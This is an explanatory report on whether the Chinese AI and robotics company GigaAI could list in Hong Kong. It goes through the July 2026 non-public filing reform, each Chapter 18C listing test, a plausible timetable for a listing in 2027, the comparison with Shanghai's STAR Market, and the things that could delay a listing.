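Hong Kong used to make most applicants publish their draft prospectus on the day they applied. Specialist technology companies, which list under Chapter 18C, have been able to keep the draft private since May 2025. On July 24, 2026, three days after Bloomberg's story about GigaAI, the exchange gave every new applicant the same choice.

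Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing (HKEX), the exchange's owner, sets out the change in its *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026). A company that files privately does not have to publish anything until after its hearing, when it releases a near-final prospectus. GigaAI could therefore apply, answer months of questions and pass its hearing before publishing any official document.

A leak would not force GigaAI to publish its draft application. The exchange previously reserved the right to require this, but it dropped that power in July. It also renamed the option from "confidential filing" to "non-public filing". The CSRC normally publishes the names of companies that have filed with it, but a company that applies privately abroad can ask it to delay publication.

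Outsiders learned from news reports that EngineAI and Moonshot had applied to list, and which banks were handling the applications, without seeing the documents. Bloomberg reported EngineAI's private filing in June, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Dina, the robot maker was working with China International Capital Corp (CICC) and Citic Securities. Reports of Moonshot's filing followed around the start of September, and China Money Network names its banks as Goldman Sachs, CICC and Deutsche Bank.

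No comparable report exists for GigaAI, which is some evidence that it had not applied by early December, because bankers, lawyers and auditors would have known about an application and reporters were already watching the company. But an application could still have gone unreported, since GigaAI is far less prominent than Moonshot and people working on a listing have good reasons to keep quiet.

A failed application can become public sooner. If the exchange returns an application because it is not substantially complete, it publishes that fact.

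### Chapter 18C, test by test

The ordinary rules require profits or substantial revenue. Chapter 18C instead sets requirements for a company's technology, value, research and backers. It divides applicants into commercial companies, with at least HK$250 million of revenue from their technology in the latest audited year, and pre-commercial companies, with less.

The table applies the tests to GigaAI at its reported valuation of $3 billion, or about HK$23.4 billion.

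| Test | Minimum | GigaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A product in one of five industries | Met |
| Market value at listing | HK$4 billion if commercial, HK$8 billion if pre-commercial | Met, if the IPO price is near recent valuations |
| Revenue | HK$250 million if commercial, none if pre-commercial | Unknown, but not a bar |
| Research | 15% of operating spending if commercial, 30% or 50% if pre-commercial | Unknown, probably met |
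| Operating record | Three financial years | Not met until the end of 2026, if only full years count |
| Early outside investors | Two to five experienced investors with large stakes for 12 months before applying | Unknown |
| All experienced outside investors | At GigaAI's value, 15% of the shares if commercial, 20% if pre-commercial | Unknown, probably met |
| Cash | 125% of the next year's costs, if pre-commercial | Unknown, probably met |

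**Technology** is the easiest test. HKEX's *Listing of Specialist Technology Companies* lists five industries: next-generation information technology, advanced hardware and software, advanced materials, new energy and environmental protection, and new food and agriculture technologies. The exchange's guidance puts artificial intelligence in the first and robotics in the second. GigaAI therefore meets this test whether it presents itself as a world-model developer or a robot maker, though the choice affects its claim to be first.

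The HK$250 million revenue threshold is about 217 million yuan at the exchange rate implied by GigaAI's valuation. Even if the Wuxi plan brought in the full 170 million yuan a year, GigaAI would fall short unless its driving simulator made up the difference. It is safer to assume that GigaAI would apply as a pre-commercial company. It would then have to show a credible path to the threshold and explain how its pilots and framework agreements would turn into sales.

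GigaAI would meet the **market value** requirement. According to Cooley's *HKEx relaxes listing rules for specialist technology companies and DeSPAC transactions* (2024), the exchange lowered its minimums of HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion for applications made by August 31, 2027. GigaAI's April valuation of just over 10 billion yuan, or about HK$11.5 billion, exceeds even the old minimums, so it doesn't need the unfinished $3 billion round to pass. A $3 billion valuation could fall by almost two-thirds and still meet the reduced pre-commercial minimum.

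The $3 billion valuation would matter if Huang wanted shares with extra votes, which let a founder keep control after selling much of the company. In July the exchange halved the main minimum value for companies with such shares, from HK$40 billion to HK$20 billion. GigaAI would meet the new minimum at $3 billion. At its April valuation, it would qualify only if it also had HK$600 million of revenue. GigaAI has not said that it wants shares with extra votes.

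The required **research spending** for a pre-commercial company is at least 30% of its operating budget if its revenue is at least HK$150 million, and at least 50% if its revenue is lower. The company must reach that share in at least two of the three years before listing, and over the three years combined. GigaAI has trained a long series of models and recorded tens of thousands of hours of data, so research probably takes up at least half of its budget. Moving quickly into making robots could lower that share, because factory and sales costs don't count as research.

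GigaAI's **operating record** determines how soon it can list. Chapter 18C requires three financial years of operation, and the July reforms left that period unchanged. Mainland companies' financial years end on December 31 and GigaAI started during 2023, so its first three full years are 2024, 2025 and 2026. The third is not yet over. Auditors would then need time to check the 2026 accounts, so trading could realistically begin in March or April 2027 at the earliest.

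If the exchange counted the partial year 2023, GigaAI would already have its three years. The exchange more likely counts only full years, since otherwise a company founded in December could count a few weeks as a year. EngineAI and Moonshot, also founded in 2023, reportedly applied in 2026, which suggests that a company of GigaAI's age can apply before the end of that year. Their applications don't show whether 2023 counts, because both companies may expect to complete their third full year before they list.

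The record must also be in the company's current line of business. GigaAI began by generating driving video and now makes humanoids. It would presumably argue that its business has always been world models, and the DriveDreamer paper of September 2023 supports that. That would be harder to argue if most of its revenue came from robots.

### The investor test

Chapter 18C uses outside investors as a check on companies without profits. PwC (2023) describes a core group of two to five "pathfinder" investors. Throughout the 12 months before the application, they must together hold at least 10% of the company or have at least HK$1.5 billion invested in it. At least two must each hold 3% or have invested HK$450 million.

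The pathfinder investor requirement could be the hardest test for GigaAI if the company applies at the end of 2026. The 3.5 billion yuan it raised between March and June would be too recent to count, so it would have to rely on investors from 2025 or earlier. It had probably raised less than HK$1.5 billion by then, so those investors would need to hold 10% of the company between them. They may well do so, because young companies sell large stakes for small sums. But the exchange also expects pathfinders to be experienced and large, normally with HK$15 billion under management, or HK$5 billion if they specialise in technology. A big company in the same industry can also qualify.

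Huawei's investment arm is the investor most likely to qualify. It had held its stake for a year by November 2026, shortly before the reported date for GigaAI's application, though the timing may be a coincidence. GigaAI would need at least one more qualifying investor, and the size of each investor's stake is not public. If GigaAI waited until late April 2027 to apply, it could also count those who invested in March and April 2026. That would make the test much easier to meet, but a debut by the end of June would be almost impossible.

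Experienced outside investors must together hold a separate minimum share of the company at the time of listing. Global Law Experts puts it at 10% to 25%, depending on the type and value of the company. The money GigaAI raised in 2026 counts toward this minimum. GigaAI probably sold about a seventh of the company in its April round alone, so it should reach 20% if enough of the buyers were large funds.

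Since the July reforms, a technology company that could list under the ordinary rules may choose Chapter 18C instead, and the exchange then drops both investor tests. At GigaAI's valuation, the simplest ordinary test would require HK$500 million of revenue (about 434 million yuan) in the latest year. GigaAI has announced nothing that suggests sales on that scale.

### Can GigaAI meet the reported timetable?

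The September press reports said GigaAI could apply as early as the end of 2026 and list in the first half of 2027. The application and listing dates need to be considered separately.

GigaAI could apply by December 31, but it would have had to appoint its sponsors by the end of October, six weeks after the press reported its conversion. Many companies choose their banks before they convert, so the schedule is not demanding. If GigaAI waits, the most likely reason is the pathfinder test.

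To start trading in 2026, GigaAI would need to have passed its hearing already. At Zhipu's speed, a company that published its near-final prospectus on December 6 would start trading on December 26. GigaAI had not published one by early December, and on the stricter reading of the operating record requirement, it could not list before 2027 anyway. The July report's date of "as early as 2026" was therefore realistic only if it referred to the application.

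To list in the first half of 2027, GigaAI might apply in late December, receive comments from the exchange and the SFC in January and February, and have its 2026 accounts audited by the end of March. The hearing would follow in April and trading would start in May, leaving about a month to spare before the end of June. A third round of comments or a slow answer from the CSRC would use up that month, so a debut in the second half of 2027 is more likely.

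### Hong Kong or Shanghai

The obvious alternative to Hong Kong is the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. Among Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a mainland listing, Moonshot chose Hong Kong, and Yang reports in *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation* that Baichuan is considering both.

Hong Kong's main attraction is foreign money. Yang says Moonshot's choice signals that it wants large institutional investors from outside the mainland, and that a Hong Kong listing can raise a company's profile with overseas customers. Hong Kong had 87 new listings in the first half of 2026, which raised HK$210.2 billion, according to Caixin's *HKEX Eases Listing Rules to Attract Innovative and Overseas Issuers* (2026). The average was about HK$2.4 billion, so an IPO of the size GigaAI might want would not be unusual.

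Hong Kong's and Shanghai's listing rules differ most for companies with little revenue. A company of GigaAI's size would normally need annual revenue of 300 million yuan to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, or 200 million if it spends heavily on research. Shanghai has another route for companies with less revenue, which regulators extended to AI in 2025, but it depends more on officials' judgement of the technology. The CSRC must also approve a Shanghai offering. Hong Kong publishes a list of tests for companies without revenue, and the CSRC's role there is narrower.

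Privacy is another reason to choose Hong Kong over the mainland. A company that wants a mainland listing normally registers for months of "tutoring" by its bank, and regulators publish the registration. GigaAI couldn't then prepare quietly and drop the plan if the market worsened.

Listing in Shanghai could also make sense, because mainland investors know Chinese robot companies better and GigaAI's state backers might prefer a domestic listing. Choosing Hong Kong would not rule out Shanghai, since many companies list in Hong Kong first and in Shanghai later. The choice probably depends on GigaAI's revenue, which is uncertain. Hong Kong offers a clearer path if sales are below 200 million yuan. If they are well above that, the choice depends more on which investors GigaAI wants.

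### What could delay a listing

A weak application would delay GigaAI the most. If the exchange returns an application as incomplete, the company can't reapply until eight weeks after the deadline for challenging the decision. According to Charltons' *Revised HKEX Listing Rules Take Effect on 24 July 2026* (2026), the exchange now also publishes its reasons and names the lawyers, accountants and other advisers involved; previously it named only the sponsor. This is one of the few parts of the July reforms that made the rules stricter. Advisers who risk public embarrassment will probably take longer over their checks, particularly for a young company whose customers and deliveries are hard to verify.

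An applicant also can't release material in Hong Kong about its share offering until the exchange has reviewed it. If the applicant does, the exchange can suspend its review of the application and delay the listing until the effect of the publicity has worn off. A founder who tells reporters that his company will be the first in the world to IPO risks such a delay, even if he speaks before applying. GigaAI therefore had a motive to call the July report a misreading, whether or not the report was true. The rule could also explain why the company has said so little about its plans since.

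On the mainland, the CSRC may ask about corporate structure and data. China Money Network reports that Moonshot had to move its parent company from overseas to China before it could file. GigaAI seems to have avoided that problem, since the company that converted in September is registered in Beijing. Its data may draw more questions, because GigaAI records in factories and homes and has sold driving software, and China restricts sending mapping data and some industrial data abroad. Nothing public suggests that the CSRC has objected to GigaAI's plans.

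GigaAI could pass every test and still postpone the listing if institutions won't pay the price its last investors paid. A company that files privately can wait for better prices without the public knowing it had planned to sell shares.
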